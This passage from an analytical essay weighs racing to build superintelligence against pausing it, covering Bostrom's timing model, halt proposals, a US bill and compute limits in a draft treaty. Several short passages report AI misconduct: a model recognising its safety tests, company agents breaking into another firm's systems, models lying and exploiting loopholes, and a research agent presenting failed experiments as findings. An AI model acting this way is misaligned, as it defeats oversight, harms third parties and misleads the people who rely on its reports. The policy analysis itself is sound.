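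"Someone will build it" is also a weaker reason to build if the rival would finish much later. Suppose the careful project stays out, the rival takes three years longer, and advances in safety reduce the risk by 10% a year in the meantime. The rival's risk falls from 15% to about 11%. Even with q at 0.9, staying out then leaves a risk of 9.8%, slightly less than the careful project's 10%.

### Whether the builder is the careful one

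Every project has reasons to think well of its own safety work. When OpenAI released Astra, it called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, the researchers who tested Astra had found that it could tell it was being tested about half the time. They told OpenAI that they could not say whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

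A small error in estimating its own risk can reverse a project's decision. If the true risk is 14% but the project estimates 10%, it will enter when q is 0.9, although staying out would be slightly safer. The unilateralist's curse implies that the projects that most underestimate their own risk are the most likely to enter.

A careful company may also become less careful once it has rivals. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's safety rules have since 2025 allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. The 10% in the inequality should therefore be the risk the project would run during a race, which may be higher than the risk it would choose without rivals.

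The best reply is to let outsiders check whether a company that claims to be careful is at least more careful than others. Anthropic has promised independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They could compare its safeguards with those of any company that gave the same access, though they could not measure the chance of a catastrophe.

### Whether taking part speeds up the others

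In Gan's model, adding a third company to a race between two raises the risk of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. The third company in the model is no more careful than the others, so a more careful one might do less harm. It would still put pressure on its rivals, because, as 80,000 Hours explains, each week that a company holds back gives the others a chance to win its customers, investors and best researchers. The new company's products and published methods also help others catch up.

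This objection is stronger against starting a new project in a small field than against staying in a crowded one. In Gan's model, a fifth company adds almost nothing to the risk, because four already race at nearly full speed. For the same reason, one of the five leaving would barely reduce it. Anthropic might therefore have been wrong to enter the race in 2021 but right to stay in it in 2026.

Amodei hopes that a careful company will change how its rivals behave, but the clearest change at OpenAI in 2026 came from an accident of its own. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. The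 accident seems to have persuaded him more than a competitor's good example. Even the rivals who backed Amodei's call in September did not bind themselves to slow down.

### What a lead of a few months can buy

The inequality applies only if the rival does not build its own advanced AI after the careful project does. If the rival also builds one, either system can fail. With the same figures as before and q at 0.9, the combined risk is 22%, compared with 13.5% if the careful project stays out. Building is then safer only if the careful project uses its lead to cut the rival's risk from 15% to about 4%. It might do this by sharing its safety methods, persuading governments to act, or stopping the rival.

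The project can also use its lead to make its own system safer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to go unusually fast once researchers can study a finished system. For illustration, he assumes that the system's risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, and 25% a year for the next 12. At those rates, a 10% risk would fall to 8.7% after six weeks, 7% after 3.6 months and 5.2% after 15.6 months.

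Bostrom regards a pause in which the leader uses up its lead this way as one of the more attractive kinds. It requires no new regulator, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But a lead of a few months is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain before models become critically dangerous.

A pause may also shrink a company's lead by more than the length of the pause. 80,000 Hours points out that if a rival's AI does all of the rival's research, a company that pauses for one month could fall several months behind. This would happen only if automated research were much faster than today's research, but a pause would also be most valuable then.

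American companies would have more time if they acted together, because their lead over China is longer than their leads over one another. Amodei argues that they could coordinate a slowdown without losing their lead over China. One careful company that got ahead of the rest could not produce this benefit without an agreement among the companies.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a government crash programme to gain a longer lead would be self-defeating. They start with two assumptions that supporters of such a programme make: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

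If the first country to build advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage, the race becomes dangerous before anyone finishes. A decisive advantage would have to include the ability to defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent, so China or Russia would see a nearly finished American project as a threat to its existence. Either country might attack data centres and chip factories, with cyber or conventional weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which players who fell behind regularly got into direct military conflict. A race could also worsen existing disputes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that it would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

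Katzke and Futerman consider three ways for the United States to avoid an attack. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. It might hide its progress, but the data centres, power use and supply chains would be visible. China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the work have more reason to attack.

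A state that avoided war would still have to control its AI. A short lead would give the state military dominance only if the AI improved extremely fast, and the faster it improved, the less time developers would have to find new ways to control it. If they did keep control, the few people in charge would also have a decisive advantage over their own country, and could use it to overthrow the democracy that the project was meant to defend.

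Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might build superintelligence despite such dangers. Suppose the United States could build it now, with a 10% chance of losing control and causing human extinction. It believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, because China would either lose control or have the United States at its mercy. Building then looks like the better choice, since 10% is less than 20%. But for someone who cares only about extinction and gives China the same 10% chance of losing control, holding back carries a 2% risk of extinction, so building is five times as dangerous.

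When the Manhattan Project's scientists considered whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Few governments would say it is better to accept domination by China than to risk human extinction from advanced AI.

Katzke and Futerman argue that ordinary self-interest is enough reason for governments to hold back from racing to build advanced AI, and don't expect them to put humanity first. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine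 chance that the other will too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

Supporters of a sprint can dispute the numbers. If a state values being left behind at −20 instead of 0, it has to be 72% sure the other side will hold back before it does the same. If it thinks winning alone is worth more than 10, it will race even when it fully trusts the other side. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by arguing that a race is terrible even for the winner. A president who believes American engineers can easily control a superintelligence would disagree, and no treaty could rest on trust alone with such a president in office.

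Their argument is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to bring military dominance. It is weaker against a country that wants better AI for its economy, or that plans to stay slightly ahead and use its lead to negotiate. Such a country needs to convince its rivals that it isn't sprinting to superintelligence, which would be hard if its companies were openly trying to automate AI research.

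### Lives that earlier AI might save

The inequality covers only catastrophes, but delay also does harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Bostrom counts about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. It could also reduce other dangers, for example by helping to prevent wars or counter new biological weapons.

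These benefits don't depend on which project builds the AI. If a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, staying out would delay the benefits by at most six months. The two main reasons for building therefore weaken each other. The more certain a company is that someone else is about to build advanced AI, the less it can claim that patients will die if it stays out. The benefits are a much stronger argument against a long worldwide halt, which would delay them for everyone.

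### Bostrom's model of timing

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance x of failure, launching increases life expectancy when

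(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Besides launching now or never, developers could launch later. To model this option, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die at the current rate of one in 40 per year. The table shows the optimal wait in his model.

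| Yearly fall in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait before launching is short when safety research is very fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The risk that remains after the best wait can still be large. When risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk reaches about 19%.

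Other assumptions change the waits. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the wait of eight months becomes 2.6 years. If the initial risk is 50% and research never reduces it, the best choice changes from launching at once to never launching. The waits are shorter if quality of life is better after the launch, and usually longer if people are averse to gambling with their lives.

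Bostrom then separates the time until AGI exists from a pause before its full release. Because he expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, he often finds it best to build AGI quickly and then pause, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the initial risk is 20%, and safety research reduces it by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best plan would be to build AGI immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, which would lower the risk to about 10%.

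This advice is dangerous in a race, because competitors can force a project to hurry and then prevent it from pausing. If the leader in that scenario skipped the five years and could then pause for only 3.6 months, the risk at launch would be about 14%, compared with 11% if it had taken the full five years before the same pause.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised Bostrom's conclusion as "we should go for it", but Bostrom says the analysis does not imply any particular policy. He does list many ways a pause could backfire. For example, work might move to less careful countries or secret military programmes, or chips and algorithms might keep improving so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

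The best launch time also differs from person to person. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to benefit from an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. But he acknowledges that a grandparent might accept a delay for a grandchild's sake. People in these groups may also disagree with him about the risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom writes at the age of 58 that he fears an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65, and he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

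### Whether future people count

In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but left it out because the text was already too long. That analysis would also count people not yet born. There could be an enormous number of them, and extinction would prevent them all from living, while a delay would harm them comparatively little. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, concluding that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

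*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk from launching AI with the risk that some other disaster ends humanity while people wait. Suppose the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and other disasters have a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity. If the only aim is humanity's long-term survival, a rough calculation puts the best wait at about 29 years, when the AI risk is just under 1%. With the same initial risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's basic model gives a wait of eight months and an AI risk at launch of 19%.

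At the current rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during those 29 years. Someone who counts only present people would find that appalling, but someone who counts all future people equally would accept it to avoid an 18-point increase in the chance of extinction. Binder warns that people who selfishly value their own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity. They may therefore respond to better safety methods by launching earlier, so such methods may not always reduce the overall risk.

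The wait also depends on how dangerous the world would be without superintelligence. If the yearly risk from other disasters is 1% instead of 0.1%, the wait that gives humanity the best chance of survival falls from 29 years to about eight. The AI risk at launch would then be about 9%. Bostrom expects these other risks to grow as technology advances, which favours an earlier launch. But some of them would come from less advanced AI built along the way, and slower development would reduce those too.

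## The case for not building it yet

A long wait makes superintelligence safer only if every project waits and people use the time to reduce the risk. The case for a halt therefore depends on politics as well as on the dangers of AI. It has four premises:

1. Superintelligence built with present methods carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.
2. Nobody can reliably check that risk beforehand.
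3. Waiting loses less than failing would.
4. Governments can make everyone wait.

### How much risk is too much

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, whose research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act forcefully and soon.

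Engineers cannot set a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal, or say with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) add, in the MIRI treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that developers have not solved much easier problems. Their models still lied to users, exploited loopholes in tasks, and broke the developers' rules when users worded a request cleverly. This is good evidence that present training methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence for near-certain extinction, which also requires an AI with the wrong goals to become strong enough to defeat everyone before anybody stops it.

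Scher and colleagues also make their case using a much lower probability of catastrophe. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and all of these numbers are opinions. But Scher and colleagues think even a 10% risk is far too high to accept. Nuclear safety rules guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

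A risk can be unacceptable and a halt can still make it worse. Let p be the risk without a halt, r the risk if a halt holds, and f the risk if governments attempt a halt and it fails. The last of these may be higher than p, because the careful projects would have stopped while others carried on. If the halt holds with probability h, it lowers the risk when

h × r + (1 − h) × f < p

If p is 10%, r is 2% and f is 20%, a halt is worth attempting only if it has at least a 56% chance of holding. If p is 90%, r is 20% and f is 95%, a 7% chance is enough. People who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares should therefore attempt a halt even if it is unlikely to hold, while those who put the risk at 10% need good reason to think it would hold.

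### A temporary halt or a permanent ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. As Roussel and colleagues quote it, the statement calls for a ban on building superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed it. MIRI also wants a halt that would end once certain conditions were met, but expects it could last for decades. In the *Summary* (2026) of its AI governance research, MIRI compares four paths for the world and accepts only one, in which governments build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it for a long halt.

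The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He opposes building AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and supports building powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. On this view, some kinds of AI should stay off limits permanently, however much safety research improves.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, combines a temporary pause on AI development with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House a day later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the ban would cover AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵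 operations, and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill's supporters included a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats then won both chambers in November. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. President Trump still sees AI as a race against China, so the bill's prospects have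 improved more in Congress than at the White House. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’* adds that computers already beat people at many narrow tasks, so regulators would face the practical problem of deciding when improvements across enough tasks add up to superintelligence.

OpenAI moved partway towards this position on 30 November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, as reported in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with the limits rising as safeguards improved. Like the supporters of a halt, they want developers to show that a stronger system is safe before building it. But they would let development continue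 up to each limit, and they left open who would enforce the limits.

### Whether developers can check first

Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop well before it becomes dangerous. They think nobody can reliably predict when an AI will develop dangerous abilities, so developers can't measure the danger before each step and stop just in time. If the limit were set too high, someone might train a dangerous model before it came into force, and governments would then have to control who ran that model as well as who trained new ones.

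Tests of finished models also have problems. OpenAI's Astra recognised about half of its evaluators' tests. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But developers have had some warning. The break-ins of 2026 revealed dangerous behaviour in systems that people could still shut down, and companies responded by pausing. Such warnings help only if a more capable system also makes its mistakes visibly and while people can still recover from them.

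The main reason to think waiting loses less than failing is that governments can end an unnecessary halt, but nobody can reverse an extinction. People would still die waiting if advanced AI would have cured their diseases. After Ansari's post, a user who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because AI research might save him. Scher and colleagues try to limit the loss by keeping existing AI available and exempting specialised systems such as self-driving cars. They admit that their treaty would also give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets to inspectors.

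### One company, one country or everyone

A pause by one company mostly gives its rivals time to catch up. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, and later described the competitive disadvantage of stopping without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Experts told Fortune that this is why laboratories want the government to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

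A company might still use its own pause as a warning. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a LessWrong post, describes a scenario in which Anthropic's lead has shrunk to a month and it finds a flaw in its newest models that it cannot fix. Anthropic announces an indefinite pause, has outside evaluators review the evidence, and presents the findings to its rivals. They would have reason to take the warning seriously because Anthropic had given up so much to issue it. Anthropic's real six-week delay was a weaker signal, and the company said the delay was not a response to any security incident.

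A pause by one country lasts only slightly longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, but the two countries did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The six months is the length of the American lead, but the real delay could be longer because a follower has less to copy once the leader stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress by learning from the leader. It takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, but would take only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the model, but the evidence that distillation has halved the American lead suggests that China's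 progress depends partly on American models.

Even a year would not be enough to solve the problems MIRI describes, and the follower might then take the lead with fewer precautions. Gan finds that some rules that reduce the leader's own risk can increase the world's risk if they slow the leader late and let its rival catch up when AI is most dangerous. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would give China "an enormous advantage".

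Most supporters of a pause want other countries to pause too. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty that China would also sign, as *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of the confusion with an imaginary dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a mutual pause and the other keeps attacking a unilateral one. Sanders's bill falls between the two. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. But American companies might have to stop years before anyone else did.

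A worldwide pause also has to set the level at which each company stops. *AI breakout time*, another LessWrong post, describes two ways to freeze development at the current frontier. Governments could hold each company at its present level, or let the slower ones catch up with the leader and then stop. The slower companies would be more willing to sign if they could catch up. But in Gan's model, equal rivals have less time to respond if one of them cheats, so the fairer agreement would be harder to keep.

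### The jump when a pause ends

Chips and ideas can pile up during a pause, and companies could use them all at once when it ends. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone trains stronger models, and potential research speed doubles every year. After a five-year pause, companies would have about 1,000 times as much computing power and could do research 32 times as fast. Gan's equations imply that if the pause came just after AI had automated machine-learning engineering, and companies then restarted at full speed, they would need about one month instead of 18 to build AI that surpasses human scientists.

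Whether this jump is more dangerous than never pausing depends on how much safety researchers learn during the pause. Gan assumes they learn as fast during a pause as at other times, and that each year of their work cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. By a rough calculation with his equations, the five-year pause would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%, despite the sudden restart. But if researchers learned only a fifth as fast while they had no newer models to study, the risk would still be about 66%.

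Governments could also prevent some of the build-up. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training, because the computing power needed for a given level of AI has been falling by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, developers could match today's models with 1/243 of the computing power. A limit on computing power alone would let AI keep improving during the halt, until even home computers became dangerous. Destroying existing chips would reduce the build-up further, but they decided against it, partly to keep present AI in use.

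Those in charge of the halt could also end it gradually, by raising the limit in small steps. If they could enforce the halt, they could probably enforce a slow restart. The jump would be much more dangerous if the halt collapsed, because the countries that had just abandoned it would be racing with everything they had stored up.

### Secret projects

A secret project gains more during a halt than in a normal race because its competitors have stopped. In a post, MIRI says that countries outside its proposed treaty could undermine it by building superintelligence themselves or hosting secret research for member countries. Even a few leading researchers who moved to these outside countries could speed up the work considerably.

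MIRI replies that most countries would not have the chips. Nvidia and other American companies design most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for etching their smallest features. If the United States, China and their allies cooperated, an outsider would find it almost impossible to make its own chips. Scher and colleagues add that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so governments could keep track of them.

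This is a good answer as long as training needs large numbers of specialised chips, but better algorithms would weaken it. A country that already has the chips and decides to cheat is a harder problem. In Gan's model, the time the follower needs to catch up with the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to less than six months after two years, because the follower's stock of chips keeps growing.

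A halt can be worthwhile even if it misses a project. In the earlier example, six open projects had a combined risk of 26%. Suppose a halt stopped all six but missed one reckless secret project, which had an even chance of finishing and, if it finished, a 50% risk of causing a catastrophe. The risk would then be 25%. Better detection would lower it further, unless the halt drove several projects underground.

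### Whether safety research can progress without stronger AI

If safety research needs more capable models, researchers might make little progress during a halt. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that alignment work and capability work are almost inseparable. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general AI system to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments, and the essay describes their record as poor.

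If a halt began now, researchers would have far better material. They could study models that deceive users, recognise tests and break into other companies' computers, and none of these problems is close to a solution. The treaty would also let them train smaller models by approved methods. They would probably learn something more from this work, but a superintelligence might fail in ways that present models do not. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up greatly once a much more capable system exists. Scher and colleagues reply that people could not safely learn from such a system's failures, because they might be unable to recover from them.

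A compromise is to pause later, when AI can do much of the safety research itself. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In its Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Safety researchers could spend the five-year pause working with AI as able as the best of them.

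Scher and colleagues would stop AI development before AI can automate AI research. They argue that after that point, AI could invent algorithms that make up for a shortage of chips, and inspectors would have to control what existing models do as well as the training of new ones. They also doubt that AI could solve alignment safely, because early systems may not be good enough and stronger ones are more likely to be dangerous. Developers would need an AI that shares their goals, or a way to get useful work out of one that doesn't.

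The disagreement is over whether people can check an AI's safety research. Kirgis and colleagues' results are discouraging, because their agent presented its failed experiments as findings. People caught those errors because they already knew the field well. If an AI made subtler mistakes in a proof that its successor was safe, people might not notice until developers had built the successor. But stopping before automation is getting harder to arrange, because AI already does a growing share of the research.

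### Enforcement and political power

A government able to stop AI research everywhere could abuse that ability. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would centralise computing power, monitor training and track researchers, all of which could serve an authoritarian state. They reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and oversight by several countries as safeguards.

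This reply works best for people who think alignment is likely to succeed. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would control the superintelligence, so there would be no dictator to compare with the inspectors. Their supporters can answer more simply that some risk of oppression is better than near-certain death. The objection is strongest if superintelligence is still decades away, because the surveillance would start immediately and might protect people from very little in the meantime. Governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research without becoming dictatorships, but AI researchers and data centres are more numerous and do far more ordinary work.

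### When waiting should end

A halt with no agreed end could become permanent by default, and ending it too early could waste the effort. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to do the development. They leave the details open.

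*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such an agreement might end. It assumes a limit on training computation that governments would raise in steps, and an American lead over China that stays at about seven months. In its scenario, China and the members of NATO have signed, but some states outside the agreement have a modest ability to build advanced AI. The signatories cannot switch off one another's data centres, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

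Finke looked for precedents in agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None specified a condition that would show the danger had passed and so end the agreement. Most set out only how a dissatisfied member could leave. Finke then graded seven ways to end or relax an AI agreement on four tests. The most important is whether the condition reflects the real risk, followed by how much freedom it leaves to states, how easily they can verify it, and whether it has worked before. The table gives the grades for the first three.

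| Condition for raising the limit | Reflects real risk | Leaves states free | Easy to verify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | The limit may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | Developers can prepare to race when it comes |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Members may dispute the reason for leaving |
| No recent AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Somebody could stage an incident to keep the limit |
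| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | A state whose membership is essential can refuse to join |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Experts and governments may disagree on what is enough |
| Conditions chosen later | Not graded | High | Not graded | States postpone the hardest decision |

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, and it is the only condition that Finke rates highly for reflecting the real risk. A council of experts could judge whether there had been enough progress, but it would need a test. One possible test is whether anyone can trick a model into producing harmful output. In one such experiment, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A company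 that wants to resume training has a strong incentive to look for a test it can pass, whether or not its AI is safe.

The absence of accidents is also poor evidence that stronger models would be safe. If the limit keeps models weak, then after a few years without accidents governments will have learned that weak models are safe, but little about the stronger ones they are thinking of allowing.

Finke recommends an agreement that combines several of the conditions. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw on four months' notice after an extraordinary event. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction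 of a leading AI data centre took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outside state suddenly acquired enough chips to compete.

Five years may be enough to agree on a test, but MIRI thinks alignment might need decades. An extension requires agreement, so a country that thinks the danger is exaggerated could refuse one and let the limit expire. A treaty that continued until its members agreed to end it would avoid this, but Finke warns that a country with too little freedom to leave is more likely to cheat.

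## Limits on computing power and on research

Countries that agree to a halt need a limit they can measure and check for as long as the halt lasts. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Like most people who have drafted such plans, they limit training compute instead.

### Why computing power

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for limiting AI through computing power. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments can use export controls to keep chips from a buyer. They can also count chips and calculations. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to control because anyone can copy a file.

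AI chips are expensive, and few companies can make them. Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, cost about $500,000 in 2025, and training a leading model takes thousands of chips. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, is another bottleneck alongside TSMC and ASML. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from a small number of factories. China is building its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues still think monitoring production is feasible.

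### Limits in law and in proposals

Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, which spares developers of smaller models the paperwork. In the European Union, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶ FLOP, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as the usual level for extra scrutiny.

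These laws rely on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari found no independent technical check on those figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom. Self-reporting may be good enough when exceeding the threshold only brings extra duties. If exceeding it is forbidden, a developer has more reason to lie, and a rival government has more reason to suspect lying.

The limits on computing power in proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Besides the treaty by Scher and colleagues, Koopmanschap and Barten list three plans with a specific limit. They are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes a worldwide "pause button", Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

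| Law or proposal | Duties, approval or a licence above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | No ban |
| California | 10²⁶ FLOP | No ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | None given | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is about 15 times the estimated training compute of GPT-5, so it would leave companies room to build stronger models. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped work that Chinese companies were already doing in 2025, since training DeepSeek-V3.2 took about four times that much.

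Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date, and it can end up too low or too high. The compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold that triggers legal duties covers more models each year. Some researchers therefore want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶. But better methods allow smaller runs to produce stronger models, which is a reason to lower it. DeepSeek-V3.2 is below the EU's threshold and GPT-4 is above it, although DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 20 points higher on Epoch AI's index. The European Commission can change the threshold without a full vote of Parliament, but the law contains no formula for doing so.

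### The draft treaty

The treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would put the United States and China in joint charge of a worldwide limit on training compute. Developers could train small models freely. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to submit their code, data and a compute estimate, then get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The treaty would ban larger runs, with possible exceptions for specialised systems. Nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to retrain an existing model.

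Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find these groups and move them to declared sites. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any, and even a broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them.

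The limit of 16 chips is meant to make a banned run impractically slow. An H100 can do 989 trillion calculations a second in the number format that the treaty uses as its standard. In training, chips reach perhaps half their top speed, so 16 of them do about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second:

10²² ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or four years. Scher and colleagues estimate times half as long because they assume a less precise number format, which an H100 processes twice as fast. The table uses the slower format and compares 16 chips with larger groups that someone might hide.

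| Training run | Rule in the treaty | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
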